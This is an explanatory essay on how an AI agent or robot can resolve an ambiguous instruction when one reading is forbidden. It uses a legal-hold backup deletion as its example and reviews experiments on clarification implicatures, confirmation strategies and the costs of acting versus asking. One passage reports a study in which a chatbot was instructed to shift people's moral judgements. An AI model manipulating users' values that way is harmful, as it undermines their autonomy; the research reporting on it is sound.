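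The model also assumes that people in good faith who can't have what they want will say nothing, but they might settle for something else. A person who wants a vase for flowers may prefer the fragile one, but if she knows the robot can't fetch it, she may ask for "the vase" and be happy with the plastic one. If everyone in good faith does this, the permitted candidate is what the speaker means 90% of the time with 2 candidates and 81% of the time with 20, so the number of forbidden candidates makes much less difference. An administrator who needs to free disk space might also accept whichever old backup the agent is allowed to delete, but one who wants to get rid of particular customer records wouldn't accept a substitute.

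### What else the agent may know

The same model can take account of other evidence through the agent's estimate of how likely each candidate is before it considers the rules. If a share g of speakers act in good faith and the rest ask for what they want whether or not it is permitted, the rules multiply the odds in favour of the permitted candidate by 1/(1 − g), which is five when g is 0.8. With two equally likely backups, the odds on June go from even to 5 to 1, the same 83% as before.

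Salience, or how much a candidate stands out, affects the starting odds. If the fragile vase is in the middle of the table and the plastic one is half hidden, the robot might reasonably put the fragile one at 70% and the plastic one at 30%. The odds on the plastic vase are then 3 to 7, and the rules raise them to 15 to 7, or 68%. The plastic vase is still the better guess, but the robot should be much less confident than if the vases had been equally prominent.

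Earlier conversation can have a larger effect. *Speaker-Specific Cues Influence Semantic Disambiguation* reviews evidence that listeners favour the object a speaker has tended to mean before. They also expect her to keep using a description they have settled on together. If they have been calling something "the silver pipe", a switch to "the shiny cylinder" slows the listener down. *Talker-Specific Generalization of Pragmatic Inferences* notes that people who have built up enough shared background can understand each other perfectly with a phrase that looks ambiguous to an outsider.

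Suppose the administrator and the agent have spent ten minutes discussing the March backup, and she then says "OK, delete the old backup." Before checking the rules, the agent might put the probability that she means March at 95%. The hold raises the probability that she means June from 5% to only 21%, the same figure as for 20 equally likely backups, where the permitted one also started at 5%. "The old backup" is hardly ambiguous here. She has most likely asked for something forbidden, so the agent should treat her instruction as it would treat "delete the March backup", rather than delete June because it is the only permitted candidate.

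Earlier conversation can also favor the reading that isn't permitted. If she asked the agent yesterday how much space deleting June would save, the agent has good reason to think she means June, whether or not there is a hold.

Good faith requires both knowing the rule and being willing to follow it, so g is the probability that the speaker knows the rule multiplied by the probability that she would comply if she knew. Suppose 98% of administrators would respect a legal hold. If this one has acknowledged the lawyers' notice, g is 0.98, and with two equally likely backups the probability that she means June is also about 98%. If the notice went out while she was on leave and there is only a 10% chance that she has seen it, g falls to about 0.1 and the probability that she means June falls to 53%. The agent then learns almost nothing from the hold about which backup she means, even though it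 has no reason to doubt her honesty. A speaker who can lift the rule may ask for the forbidden candidate because she intends to allow it.

An agent can often check such things. It may be able to see whether she was on the mailing list for the notice, has opened it, or placed the hold herself. The algorithm doesn't use this kind of information.

The administrator's choice of words can also be evidence. *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games* describes a model of a listener who considers how likely a speaker would be to use a given word for each object she might mean. An administrator who knows about the hold and wants June deleted might think "the old backup" is clear enough, since the hold rules out March. One who wants March deleted and knows there are two backups has more reason to name the month. If half the people who want March deleted would name the month, the phrase "the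 old backup" doubles the odds that she means June, which raises the probability in the original example from 83% to 91%.

This works only if she knows about both backups. If she thinks the June backup is already gone, "the old backup" is the natural way to refer to the March one, and she has no reason to say more.

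## What does a question suggest when one reading is forbidden?

A clarifying question can suggest what an agent is willing to do. Suppose an administrator tells a robot to punch "the student" and it replies, "Do you mean Alice or Bob?" She will probably conclude that it is willing to punch one of them, although it hasn't said so. Linguists call this kind of unstated suggestion an implicature.

Williams described the problem in a short conference report in 2018. He and Jackson then studied it in four experiments, and it is the main reason their algorithm checks the rules before the robot asks anything. The experiments give some support to checking first, but much less guidance on what to do when only one candidate passes.

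### Why the question sounds like an offer

Jackson and Williams explain the implicature with two of Grice's norms of conversation. People should ask for information that is relevant to what happens next, and for no more of it than they need. If the robot is going to refuse anyway, it makes no difference whether the speaker means Alice or Bob. A listener who assumes that the robot follows these norms will therefore think the answer matters, which would be true only if the robot were willing to punch at least one of them.

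Refusing later doesn't fully correct the false impression. In their example, the person picks Alice and the robot says "I cannot punch Alice because it is forbidden." The person may still think it would punch Bob. A speaker can cancel an implicature by contradicting it, so "I don't punch people" would rule out punching either student. But by then the person has spent part of the conversation believing the robot would punch someone.

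Williams, Jackson and Lockshin (2018), in *A Bayesian Analysis of Moral Norm Malleability during Clarification Dialogues*, give a slightly different explanation. They draw on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that anyone who says something claims, among other things, to be truthful about their intentions. In their example, a robot asks, "Would you like me to run over Tina Perez or Tina Ortiz?" The question is truthful only if the robot intends to run over one of them, but it has no such intention and is only trying to work out which Tina the speaker means.

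Jackson and Williams warn that if a robot asks about a forbidden reading, people may wrongly believe that it would break a rule, and trust it less. People may also start to think that the rule matters less, because they learn norms partly from those around them and tend to treat talking robots as social beings.

Some questions suggest reluctance instead, such as "Do you really want me to knock over a computer?", one of the replies that Jackson and Williams hoped to test. A question may also suggest less if people regard it as routine. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) reports that people don't often ask for clarification when an instruction is ambiguous, and that language models designed for reasoning are more likely to. People used to software that asks about everything might stop treating its questions as a sign of willingness, but nobody seems to have tested this.

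### The experiments of 2018 and 2019

For the first experiment, Williams, Jackson and Lockshin recruited 47 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. The participants read about a robot that had received "some rudimentary ethical training" and had two computers in front of it, both important laboratory equipment. They rated how permissible it would be for the robot to destroy one of the computers, from 1 (completely impermissible) to 7 (completely permissible). They also rated how permissible the robot would think this was, and how likely the robot was to obey an order to do it. Then they imagined telling the robot "Destroy the computer" and hearing it ask "Do you mean the one on the left or the one on the right?", and gave the same ratings again.

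After the robot's question, participants' average rating of how permissible the destruction was rose from 2.4 to 3.8, which was still slightly closer to impermissible than permissible. Their rating of the robot's own view rose from 3.1 to 4.6. Their expectation that the robot would obey rose from 4.1 to 5.2, so they had been fairly ready to believe this even before the question.

This experiment had no control group. Participants might have changed their ratings just because they were asked the same questions twice and guessed that something was supposed to have changed. Jackson and Williams therefore ran a second text experiment with 60 people, reported in *Robot* (2018). In one group, the person said "Inspect the computer" and the robot asked which one to inspect. In the other, the person said "Destroy the computer" and the robot asked which one to destroy. Both groups rated destroying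 a computer before and after the exchange, and the ratings rose more in the second group.

The control group doesn't entirely rule out guessing. People who read about an order to destroy a computer might well have thought that their views on destroying computers should have changed, while people who read about an inspection had no reason to think so. Mechanical Turk workers are also used to taking part in studies. Williams, Jackson and Lockshin mention research suggesting that the median worker had completed more than 300.

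In the third experiment, reported by Jackson and Williams in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms* (2019), 58 people watched a video of Pepper, a humanoid robot 1.2 metres tall. Pepper told a colleague that Dan's experiment had been running all night on one of the two computers in the room. After giving their first ratings, participants watched a second video. For 29 of them, the colleague asked Pepper to inspect "the computer"; for the other 29, the colleague asked Pepper to knock it over. In both versions, Pepper asked whether to do this to the one on the left or the one on the right.

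Ratings again rose more in the group that heard the harmful request, both for the participants' own views and for what they thought the robot believed. Each difference was about one standard deviation (a measure of how much the changes varied from person to person), which psychologists usually call a large effect. But the study was small, and the 95% intervals ran from about 0.5 to 1.6 standard deviations, so the true effects could be considerably smaller or larger.

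### What the Bayes factors mean

The researchers report the strength of their evidence as Bayes factors, which compare how probable the results are under two hypotheses. In the 2019 study, the hypotheses were that the ratings changed equally in both groups and that they changed by different amounts. For the robot's presumed view, the results were 331.1 times as probable under the second hypothesis.

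| Experiment | Participants | Bayes factor for the robot's presumed view | Bayes factor for participants' own view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams, Jackson and Lockshin, text, no control group | 47 | 1,319 | 1,069 |
| Jackson and Williams, text, "inspect" or "destroy" | 60 | 9,397.6 | 106.8 |
| Jackson and Williams, video, "inspect" or "knock over" | 58 | 331.1 | 309.6 |

Researchers often describe a Bayes factor above 100 as decisive, but the probability that a hypothesis is true also depends on how plausible it was to begin with. Someone who had given it a 1% chance would multiply odds of 1 to 99 by 331.1, which gives about 3.3 to 1, or 77%. A Bayes factor below 1 favours the hypothesis of no difference. Jackson and Williams got 0.3 when they compared people who had read about the order to destroy a computer with those who had watched the order to knock one over. This is mild evidence that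 text and video had the same effect.

The figures depend on the method of analysis. Jackson and Williams also analysed the 2019 ratings in a way that allowed for each participant's first answers, and the figure for the robot's presumed view rose from 331.1 to 16,511. Both figures are strong evidence that the two groups differed, but they don't show how large the difference was or what caused it.

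### Did the robot's question cause the change?

In the experiments with a control group, the groups differed in the human's request as well as the robot's question. Only one group heard a person ask a robot to destroy or knock over a computer. If a colleague calmly asks a robot to knock over a computer, an observer may suppose there is a good reason, such as that the computer is already broken. Jackson and Williams acknowledge that the ratings might therefore have gone up even if Pepper had stayed silent. They also say the increase could come from hearing about the idea repeatedly.

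In his dissertation, Jackson considers whether participants trusted the colleague, who otherwise seemed polite and reasonable. He doubts that this was a problem, because participants clearly thought at the start that knocking over a computer was impermissible. But they gave those first ratings before they heard the request, so the ratings can't show what effect it had. Jackson also suggests collecting the first ratings after the request and just before the robot's question, which would isolate the effect of the question much more cleanly.

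It is also unclear what participants inferred. Jackson and Williams suggest that people may have concluded that damaging important equipment is acceptable, that the robot knew these computers weren't really important, or that its designer had a good reason for making it able to destroy them. Only the first conclusion would clearly weaken the norm. Someone who reached the second could still object to destroying important equipment as strongly as before.

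The researchers expected that people who knew more about robots might treat the suggestion as accidental. Experience made no visible difference in the 2019 study, but the study had little chance of detecting one because only six of the 58 participants rated their experience at 4 or higher on a scale from 1 to 7.

### The cash-box study

Jackson and Williams evaluated their algorithm with two videos that show the same human request. A person arrives at the office, learns from Pepper that nobody else is there, decides they deserve a bonus and asks Pepper to steal the cash box. In one video, Pepper asks whether to steal the green cash box or the red one, as the older software would. In the other, it uses the new algorithm and says it can't steal either box because stealing is forbidden. Eighty people each watched one video and gave ratings.

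Those who saw the refusal thought the robot was more intelligent (Bayes factor 797.6) and its response more appropriate (7,691.4). They also thought the robot would consider the theft less permissible (12,924.4), as expected, since it had just said that stealing was forbidden. They themselves also considered it less permissible for the robot to carry out the theft (18.7).

Jackson and Williams regard the effect on people's own moral judgements as one of the most serious issues, but it has by far the weakest support of the four. Someone who started with even odds would now be about 95% confident that the videos had different effects on these judgements, while someone who started at 1% would be only 16% confident.

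The request was the same in both videos, so it can't explain the difference. But the study compared a question with a refusal, so the question might have made the theft seem more acceptable, or the refusal might have made it seem less acceptable. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because participants gave no ratings before the video and no group saw a neutral reply. Jackson and Williams allow for both when they conclude that their approach reinforced the norm against stealing, or at least avoided weakening it.

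The video with the question also ended early. In a real conversation, the person would have chosen a box and Pepper would have refused to steal it. Jackson and Williams accept that showing those two steps might have reduced the differences, but doubt that it would have eliminated them, because refusing to steal one box doesn't rule out stealing the other. They may be right, but participants gave their ratings when Pepper seemed most willing to steal. If a refusal follows immediately, the false impression may do little harm unless someone acts on it first.

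In all four experiments, online participants rated conversations they had read or watched. Jackson and Williams had a good reason for this in the cash-box study, since they couldn't ethically make participants request something the participants considered immoral. But the ratings don't show whether anyone would behave differently, or whether the effect would last beyond the survey. The similar results for text and video suggest that it makes little difference whether people imagine giving the order or watch someone else give it, but they don't show what would happen if people gave it to a real robot.

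### Replications and chatbots

No other laboratory seems to have repeated these experiments. Jackson and Williams treated their 2019 video study as a partial replication of the second text experiment and calculated how much new evidence it added, with Bayes factors of 1,773.8 for the robot's presumed view and 2,103.5 for the participants' own. But both studies changed the human's request together with the robot's question, so their agreement doesn't remove that confound. Williams also took part in a larger replication, in which Mott, Smith and colleagues (2025) recruited 200 people online, but it concerned how robots should word their responses to unethical commands. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), people rated a robot's replies to unsafe commands, but the replies were compliance and two kinds of refusal, with no questions among them.

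Jackson and Williams noted in 2019 that nobody knew whether the effect would occur with assistants that have no body, such as Apple's Siri. The same uncertainty applies to a software agent that manages backups. There is good evidence that chatbots can change people's moral judgements when they take a side. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people discussed four moral scenarios with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgements and four with a control chatbot. The first chatbot made their judgements stricter or more lenient, as instructed, and the effect was stronger two weeks later, while the control chatbot had no effect. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) found that advice about whether to sacrifice one life to save five influenced people even when it came without an argument.

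These studies make it plausible that a chatbot's apparent approval could influence people, since advice can sway them even when it gives no reasons. But explicit advice is much clearer than a hint in a question. The control conversations also show that discussing a moral scenario with a chatbot doesn't necessarily change anyone's mind.

Studies of how chatbots respond to harmful requests tend not to look at clarification separately. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) sorts responses into types that include direct refusal, partial compliance and full compliance, but has no type for a clarifying question. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,200 responses from 16 language models and counted a response as non-compliant if it didn't deliver what the user had asked for. By that definition, if a user asked for help hurting "the student", a chatbot that asked which student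 would be in the same category as one that refused, even though the user would learn very different things from the two replies.

### When one candidate is permitted

In all four experiments, every candidate was forbidden. Both computers were important, and taking either cash box would have been theft. None of the experiments therefore gives direct evidence about acting on the only permitted candidate. The robot that used the new algorithm refused, without fetching anything or stating an assumption.

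The argument from Grice's norms also works differently when one reading is permitted. In the backup case, asking is relevant because the administrator's answer affects what the agent does next. It will delete June if she says June and refuse if she says March. If the question suggests that the agent will carry out at least one reading of her instruction, the suggestion is true.

A question that lists both backups is still misleading. If a waiter asks "Soup or salad?", the customer assumes the kitchen has both. If the agent asks "Do you mean March or June?", the administrator may likewise assume the agent is free to delete either. If she hasn't heard about the legal hold, she may take the question as a sign that the agent has checked and found no problem, and delete March herself. She would do so because she wrongly believed there was no hold, not because she had come to care less about legal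 holds.

The agent can avoid this by mentioning the hold, whether or not it waits for an answer.

| Reply to "delete the old backup" | What the administrator may infer about March |
|---|---|
| "Do you mean March or June?" | The agent is willing to delete it. |
| "Which backup do you mean?" | The agent may be willing to delete it, or may not have checked. |
| "Do you want me to delete June?" | Nothing definite. If she meant March, she may say so and expect the agent to delete it. |
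| "Do you want me to delete June? March is under a legal hold." | The agent will not delete it. |
| "I'm assuming you mean June, so I'm deleting it now." | Nothing definite. |
| "I'm assuming you mean June, so I'm deleting it now. March is under a legal hold." | The agent will not delete it. |

Jackson and Williams considered a confirmation question for the vases that also ruled out the forbidden vase. They decided against it because it would take extra time and effort, not because it would suggest a willingness to get the fragile vase.

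The implicature is therefore a good reason not to offer the administrator a choice between March and June. But it doesn't justify deleting June without waiting for her reply, because asking her to confirm June while ruling out March avoids the false suggestion equally well.

Some chatbot instructions even favour asking in this situation. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) includes a prompt that tells a chatbot to refuse clearly harmful requests without asking for clarification, as Jackson and Williams also recommend when every candidate is forbidden. But the prompt also tells the chatbot to ask one clarifying question if a request is ambiguous in a way that affects safety. If deleting March counts as a safety matter, a chatbot with that prompt would ask about "the old backup", whereas Jackson and Williams's robot would act.

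Researchers could test this with Pepper and the two computers, one broken and ready for scrap and the other running Dan's experiment. A colleague would ask Pepper to take "the computer" apart. One group of participants would see Pepper ask which one. A second group would see it ask whether the colleague means the broken one, and a third would see it say that it assumes so and start work. In the second and third versions, Pepper would also say that it can't touch Dan's. Participants would then rate how likely Pepper would have been to take Dan's computer apart. If the account of the implicature is right, only the first version should make that seem likely.

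The same experiment could look for a difference between confirming and acting that the table leaves out. By waiting for a yes, the agent shows some doubt that the administrator meant June. If she knows about the hold, she may resent the suggestion that she might have been asking it to destroy evidence. If the agent instead states its assumption and acts, it gives her the benefit of the doubt, though she may still wonder why it mentioned March.

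## When is it better to act and say so than to ask for confirmation?

A confirmation question takes some of the administrator's time whether or not the agent has understood her. If the agent acts and states its assumption instead, she loses almost no time when it is right, but it may cause her a great deal of trouble when it is wrong. Jackson and Williams reserve confirmation for cases where a mistake would be very serious, and a rough calculation can show how serious it has to be to justify asking.

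### A simple cost comparison

The values in this illustration are invented. It may help to think of the costs as minutes of the administrator's time.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Probability that the agent's reading is right | 0.95 |
| c | Probability that someone corrects a wrong assumption in time | 0.8 |
| r | Loss if someone does | 1 |
| L | Loss if nobody does | 20 or 200 |
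| q | Cost of asking and waiting | 0.5 |

If the agent acts on a wrong reading, the loss is r with probability c and L with probability 1 − c. The agent should therefore act when

(1 − p)(cr + (1 − c)L) < q

If L is 20, the expected loss from acting is 0.05 × (0.8 + 4), or 0.24. That is less than the 0.5 expected from asking, so the agent should act. If L is 200, the expected loss from acting is 0.05 × (0.8 + 40), or 2.04, so the agent should ask. The two options have the same expected loss when L is 46.

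Rearranging the formula shows that the agent should act only if its confidence, p, is higher than 1 − q/(cr + (1 − c)L). This threshold is about 90% when L is 20 and 98.8% when L is 200. In the earlier model of good faith, an agent with two equally likely backups could be 83% sure that the administrator meant June, which is too low in both cases. If she had acknowledged the lawyers' notice, the agent could be 98% sure, which is enough when L is 20 but not when L is 200.

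Fetching a vase is an easy case, since the speaker will see a mistake and the robot can undo it. If L is only 2, the robot should act even if it is just 60% sure, since 0.4 × (0.8 + 0.4) is 0.48. Jackson and Williams's rule looks sensible partly because their example is so easy to reverse.

If an agent can permanently delete a backup in a second, nobody can object in time, so c is close to zero and the condition for acting becomes (1 − p)L < q. At 95% confidence, the agent should ask if a mistake would set people back more than ten minutes, and losing a backup that somebody needs will usually set them back more than that. But suppose the storage system keeps deleted backups for 30 days, and someone would almost certainly notice the mistake by then. With c at 0.99 and L at 200, the expected loss from acting is only 0.15 minutes. The agent can learn more from checking whether the system keeps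 deleted backups than from refining its estimate of what the administrator meant.

If she has gone home, she can't correct an assumption or answer a question, so her absence changes two of the quantities. If the job can wait until morning, q is still small and the agent should ask. If the disk will fill up overnight and halt the company's systems, q might be 300, while acting on a 95% guess about a backup worth 200 has an expected loss of 10.

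The formula assumes that a question always prevents the mistake. It also leaves out other people's losses unless the designer includes them in L. A colleague could lose a month's work if June disappears, even if the administrator loses nothing.

### Earlier systems that chose between acting and asking

Weighing these drawbacks is much older than today's agents. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a program that read a user's incoming email and offered to put meetings in the calendar. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted this help from the text of a message, and used that estimate to decide whether to do nothing, ask, or fill in an appointment without asking.

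Horvitz gave each outcome a value between 0 and 1 and chose the option with the highest expected value. With the invented values below, the program would do nothing if the probability was under 40%, ask between 40% and 86%, and act above 86%.

| | User wants the help | User doesn't want it |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Do nothing | 0.3 | 1 |

The upper threshold is the point where acting and asking are equally good. Acting is worth p and asking is worth 0.9p + 0.6(1 − p), so they are equal when p is 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86. Horvitz pointed out that these thresholds depend on the circumstances. An unwanted window is more annoying to someone who is concentrating on something else, so the program should be surer before opening one. If the user is in a hurry, failing to help is worse, so the program should act at a lower probability. Users could also set the thresholds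 themselves.

LookOut could reasonably do nothing when in doubt because nobody had asked it for anything, but here the administrator has given an instruction and expects a result. Horvitz's table also has a single value for unwanted action, whereas the formula above treats caught and uncaught mistakes separately.

A robot at Brown University made a similar calculation while handing people objects. In *Reducing Errors in Object-Fetching Interactions through Social Feedback* (2017), Whitney, Rosen and colleagues gave it a reward of 10 for choosing the right object, −12.5 for the wrong one, −6 for pointing at an object and asking "this one?", and −1 for waiting. They started from the number of seconds each action took, then adjusted the values to make the robot quick and accurate.

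With these rewards, if one question were certain to settle the matter, asking and then choosing correctly would be worth 4. Choosing immediately is worth 10p − 12.5(1 − p), which is more than 4 when p is above 73%. The robot actually planned further ahead and allowed for unclear answers. Its choice ended the exchange, so nobody could correct a mistake, and c was zero.

Sixteen people each made 54 requests for one of six objects: two bowls, two markers and two spoons. For half of the requests, the matching objects lay side by side and were hard to tell apart by pointing. Each person tried a robot that never asked, one that always asked at least once, and one that asked only when it calculated that asking was the better choice.

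| The robot that asked selectively, compared with | Matching objects close together | Matching objects far apart |
|---|---|---|
| One that never asked | 11.1% more accurate, no reliable difference in time | No reliable difference |
| One that always asked | 1.05 seconds faster, no reliable difference in accuracy | 3.28 seconds faster, no reliable difference in accuracy |

Selective asking was 25% faster overall than always asking. More questions didn't make the robot more accurate, though Whitney and colleagues had expected them to, because each answer gave the speech recognizer another chance to make a mistake. It repeatedly transcribed "yes" as "hand". The robot that never asked could also waste time, because when it was unsure it could only wait, and the person didn't realize that it needed more information.

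*Improved Inference of Human Intent by Combining Plan Recognition and Language Feedback* (2023) had a similar result in simulation. A robot that asked selectively about a person's progress through a task was about as accurate as one that always asked, and it asked 68% fewer questions. In both studies the robot had to find out what the person wanted or was doing, and no rule excluded any of the options. The results support asking selectively, but they don't show how much a rule that excludes some options should increase confidence in those that remain.

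### How often do people correct a wrong assumption?

The case for acting depends heavily on c. The best measurements of c come from telephone systems that had to check whether they had recognized the caller's words correctly.

Krahmer, Swerts and colleagues (1999), in *Problem Spotting in Human-Machine Interaction*, give an example from a Dutch train timetable service. When a caller says she wants to go to Swalmen, the system can confirm this explicitly by asking "Do you want to go to Swalmen?" Or it can confirm implicitly by asking "When do you want to travel to Swalmen?", which mentions its assumption while moving on to the next question. Implicit confirmation resembles a stated assumption because the system carries on unless the caller objects.

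An implicit confirmation, which builds the system's assumption into its next question, saves a turn when the assumption is right. When it is wrong, the caller has to ignore the question and challenge the assumption. In 120 dialogues, callers used an average of 3.4 words to respond to a mistaken explicit confirmation and 7.1 to respond to a mistaken implicit one. Only 15% of their replies to mistaken implicit confirmations contained a "no", although 92% corrected something. An agent that states an assumption therefore can't just watch for the word "no", because a reply like "Isn't that the one with the spring invoices?" may also be an objection.

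The 92% would be an encouraging value for c, but Krahmer and colleagues excluded the cases that matter here, in which the caller accepted a wrong result by accident or on purpose.

In *Error Awareness and Recovery in Conversational Spoken Language Interfaces*, Bohus (2007) analysed 449 sessions with RoomLine, a telephone system for reserving conference rooms at Carnegie Mellon University. Besides making planned confirmations, RoomLine sometimes repeated details in passing, as in "I found 3 rooms Monday between 2 and 4 p.m."

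| How RoomLine raised a wrong detail | Cases | Users who tried to correct it at once |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit confirmation | 279 | 250 (90%) |
| Implicit confirmation | 229 | 111 (48%) |
| Mention in passing | 457 | 138 (30%) |

If c is 0.48 and L is 20, the expected loss from acting in the illustration rises from 0.24 to 0.54, and the agent should ask instead.

But many of the errors that users ignored made no difference to them. If RoomLine wrongly recorded that a user wanted a whiteboard, she could still book a suitable room. Users didn't immediately correct 118 mistaken implicit confirmations. They corrected 49 of these later, including 47 serious errors that interfered with the task, and left another 14 serious errors uncorrected. Bohus doesn't report how many of the 111 immediate corrections concerned serious errors, but the totals imply that users eventually corrected between 77%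 and 92% of the serious ones. The 0.8 in the illustration is therefore plausible if a later correction still helps, but much too high for an immediate, permanent deletion.

The comparison between explicit and implicit confirmation isn't entirely fair. RoomLine usually used explicit confirmation when it had lower confidence in its speech recognition, and it couldn't use implicit confirmation for every detail. Its users were also on the phone, listening to each sentence, while an administrator may not be looking at the window with the agent's messages.

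Explicit questions also worked better than the 90% figure suggests. Users said yes to only about 1% of the questions that contained a mistake, and most of the others who didn't correct it were trying to change the subject. A system that acts only after a clear yes would therefore have made few mistakes. People may be less careful when they approve dozens of requests a day, but they would then probably overlook stated assumptions too, so inattention isn't a reason to prefer acting over asking.

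Work on human conversation helps explain why people let errors pass. Herbert Clark and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs argued in *Referring as a Collaborative Process* (1986) that a speaker and a listener work out together what a phrase refers to, and try to keep their combined effort low. Krahmer and colleagues use this principle to predict how callers respond. One person presents something, and the other accepts it or signals a problem. Acceptance can be very brief, and going on to the next step is often enough. Objecting takes more effort, so people are less likely to do it when an error has no consequences for them.

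When the agent announces that it takes "the old backup" to mean the June backup, it offers the administrator a reading to accept. If she reads the message and goes on to her next instruction, she has probably accepted it. If she is in a meeting, the agent can't infer anything from her silence. It also can't infer much if she has read the message but doesn't know that the June backup matters to a colleague.

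### What a question costs

Questions can frustrate people as well as take up their time. Nuance's *Requesting confirmation*, design guidance from a maker of speech software, warns that unnecessary confirmation can double the length of an interaction and frustrate users. It recommends confirming related items together. Komatani, Ono and colleagues (2022), in *Lexical Acquisition during Dialogues through Implicit Confirmation*, found that repeating the same type of question annoyed people. A user who doesn't mind one question about a backup may therefore be annoyed by the tenth that day.

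The effort of answering matters too. Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026) point out in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* that a question which separates the candidates efficiently may still be hard for a person to answer, and that wrong or unsure answers lead to more questions. Their robot therefore also takes into account how easily a person can answer. An administrator can probably answer a question about "the June backup" at once. If the agent calls it by a 12-digit identifier, she may have to look it up or may say yes without checking.

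Leaving people to step in when they see a problem also has a drawback. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) first watched eight people supervise agents on multi-step tasks such as booking travel and filling in spreadsheets. Seven disliked checking the work only at the end. Six said that being able to interrupt an agent still left them unsure when to check. They had to keep watching because they could easily miss an error if they looked away. Participants also found checking every step tedious, and one would rather have done the task herself.

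When these people found an error, they typically worked out where it had started, corrected it, and had the agent redo everything after that point. Zhou and colleagues built a model that schedules checks to minimize total expected time, including time spent redoing work. In a second study with 48 participants, the schedule cut completion time by 13.5% compared with a single check at the end, and 39 of them preferred the schedule.

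The study didn't include an agent that stated its assumptions and carried on, so it can't show whether asking is better than that. More reliable agents would also need fewer checks. But the study does show why an early misreading can do a lot of damage. If the agent deletes the wrong backup as the last step of a job, the damage is limited to that backup. If it misidentifies "the old backup" at the start, then archives files and reorganizes storage on that basis, somebody may have to undo all of it. L grows with each step that depends on the reading, while the burden of asking stays about the same.

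### What a useful stated assumption contains

Like the robot fetching the vase, the agent can name the reading it has chosen, the one it has ruled out, and the reason:

"I'm taking 'the old backup' to mean the one from June, because the March one is under a legal hold."

Naming June lets the administrator compare the agent's reading with what she meant. "I'm deleting the backup that policy allows" would be accurate, but she would have to work out which one that was. Naming March shows her that the agent knows about both. If she meant a third backup that the agent hasn't found, she may notice that the message doesn't mention it. Giving the reason lets her object if she knows that the lawyers have lifted the hold.

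The message also has to be hard to miss. RoomLine's users corrected fewer errors when the system mentioned a detail in passing than when it asked them to confirm it. Those situations differed in other ways, but it would still be unwise to put the assumption deep in a progress report.

The message also has to arrive early enough for the administrator to notice it, read it, realize what is wrong and reply. She has to object before the first step that the agent can't reverse, which may come before the deletion itself. For example, the agent might begin by overwriting the only index to the June backup.

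Finally, someone has to be there to read the explanation. If an agent runs at 3 a.m. when nobody is watching, c is zero however good the explanation in its log is.

The agent can repeat its reading when it reports the result, so that someone has a last chance to spot a mistake. *Modeling Dialogue Control Strategies to Relieve Speech Recognition Errors* gives a spoken example. When a user asks for the entrance fee of the Kinkakuji temple, a system can reply "You can enter Kinkakuji temple by 500 yen" instead of "it's 500 yen". The longer answer shows which temple the system heard. Similarly, "I've deleted the June backup" is better than "Done". If that was the wrong backup and the storage system keeps deleted files for a while, the administrator may still be able to recover it.

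### Mentioning the forbidden candidate tactfully

An administrator who meant June may take the mention of the legal hold as an accusation. *Tact in Noncompliance* (Jackson, Wen and Williams, 2019) studied how the wording of a robot's refusal affects people's opinion of the robot. It used the idea of face, the public self-image that people want others to respect. A refusal on moral grounds threatens the face of the person who gave the instruction because it expresses disapproval of what she wanted.

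Fifty-eight people watched videos in which Pepper, the humanoid robot from the cash-box study, taught two students the game Battleship. When one student left the room, the other asked Pepper either to give a hint about how to win or to check the absent student's wallet for money. Pepper replied with a mild question, such as "Are you sure that you should be asking me to look in her wallet?", or with a rebuke, such as "You shouldn't ask me to look in her wallet. It's wrong!" Each participant saw all four combinations of request and reply.

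Participants thought the rebuke was much too harsh for the hint request (Bayes factor 88,850), and this was the only combination that clearly made them like Pepper less. There was weak evidence that they thought the mild question wasn't harsh enough for the wallet request (Bayes factor 2.7), but this combination didn't noticeably affect how much they liked the robot. Jackson and colleagues conclude that a refusal should match the seriousness of the request, and that a designer who is unsure should prefer the milder wording.

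This advice applies even more strongly when a permitted reading exists. If the agent is 95% sure that the administrator meant June, a warning about destroying evidence would be undeserved 19 times out of 20. The agent can describe the backup instead. Saying "March is under a legal hold" informs her without suggesting that she wanted to break the rule.

The mild wording didn't seem to make the requests more acceptable. Participants' views on whether Pepper should comply depended on the request, not the reply they saw. Jackson and colleagues suggest this was because neither reply implied that Pepper was willing to comply, as asking which computer to destroy would have.

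An agent can be tactful without hiding the rule behind a technical excuse. Jackson and colleagues argue that a robot should sometimes give a moral reason for refusing even if it is also physically unable to do what someone asks, because otherwise it may seem to condone the request. Suppose March is under a hold and also on a server that the agent can't reach. If the agent mentions only the server, a helpful administrator might give it access.

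The experiment didn't include a reply that accepts one reading and rules out another. Jackson and Williams also leave open whether their robot's wording might make people like it less.

### Options between acting and asking

An agent doesn't always have to choose between acting immediately and waiting for as long as it takes to get a yes.

**Announcing a delay.** The agent can say that it will delete June at 3 p.m. unless the administrator objects. She doesn't have to reply if the agent is right, and has more time to reply if it is wrong. In the illustration, an immediate permanent deletion with L at 20 has an expected loss of 1. If a delay raises c from zero to 0.8, the expected loss falls to 0.24 plus any loss from the delay itself, so announcing a delay is better than asking if the delay adds less than 0.26. With L at 200, asking is still much better.

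A delay before acting is useful only if the user is likely to see the agent's message in time. LookOut, by contrast, didn't act if the user ignored its question. It waited for a time that depended on how likely she was to want help, then made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. That was a sensible default for an uninvited offer. Silence after an instruction is better evidence of agreement, but before permanently deleting anything, the agent should usually have some sign that the user has read its message.

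The agent can take a reversible first step by moving June to a holding area and deleting it permanently after a month. This leaves time to undo a mistake without making the administrator answer a question. Horvitz similarly advised designing programs to do less, but do it correctly, when they are unsure. When LookOut couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar to the right week and let the user choose. Otherwise, it filled in an appointment for her to correct and save.

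But the reversible step may not achieve what she wanted. Moving June to a holding area on the same disk frees no space. And a month is long enough only if somebody would miss the backup in that time. If the company opens its June records once a year, for the audit, the grace period could end before anyone notices.

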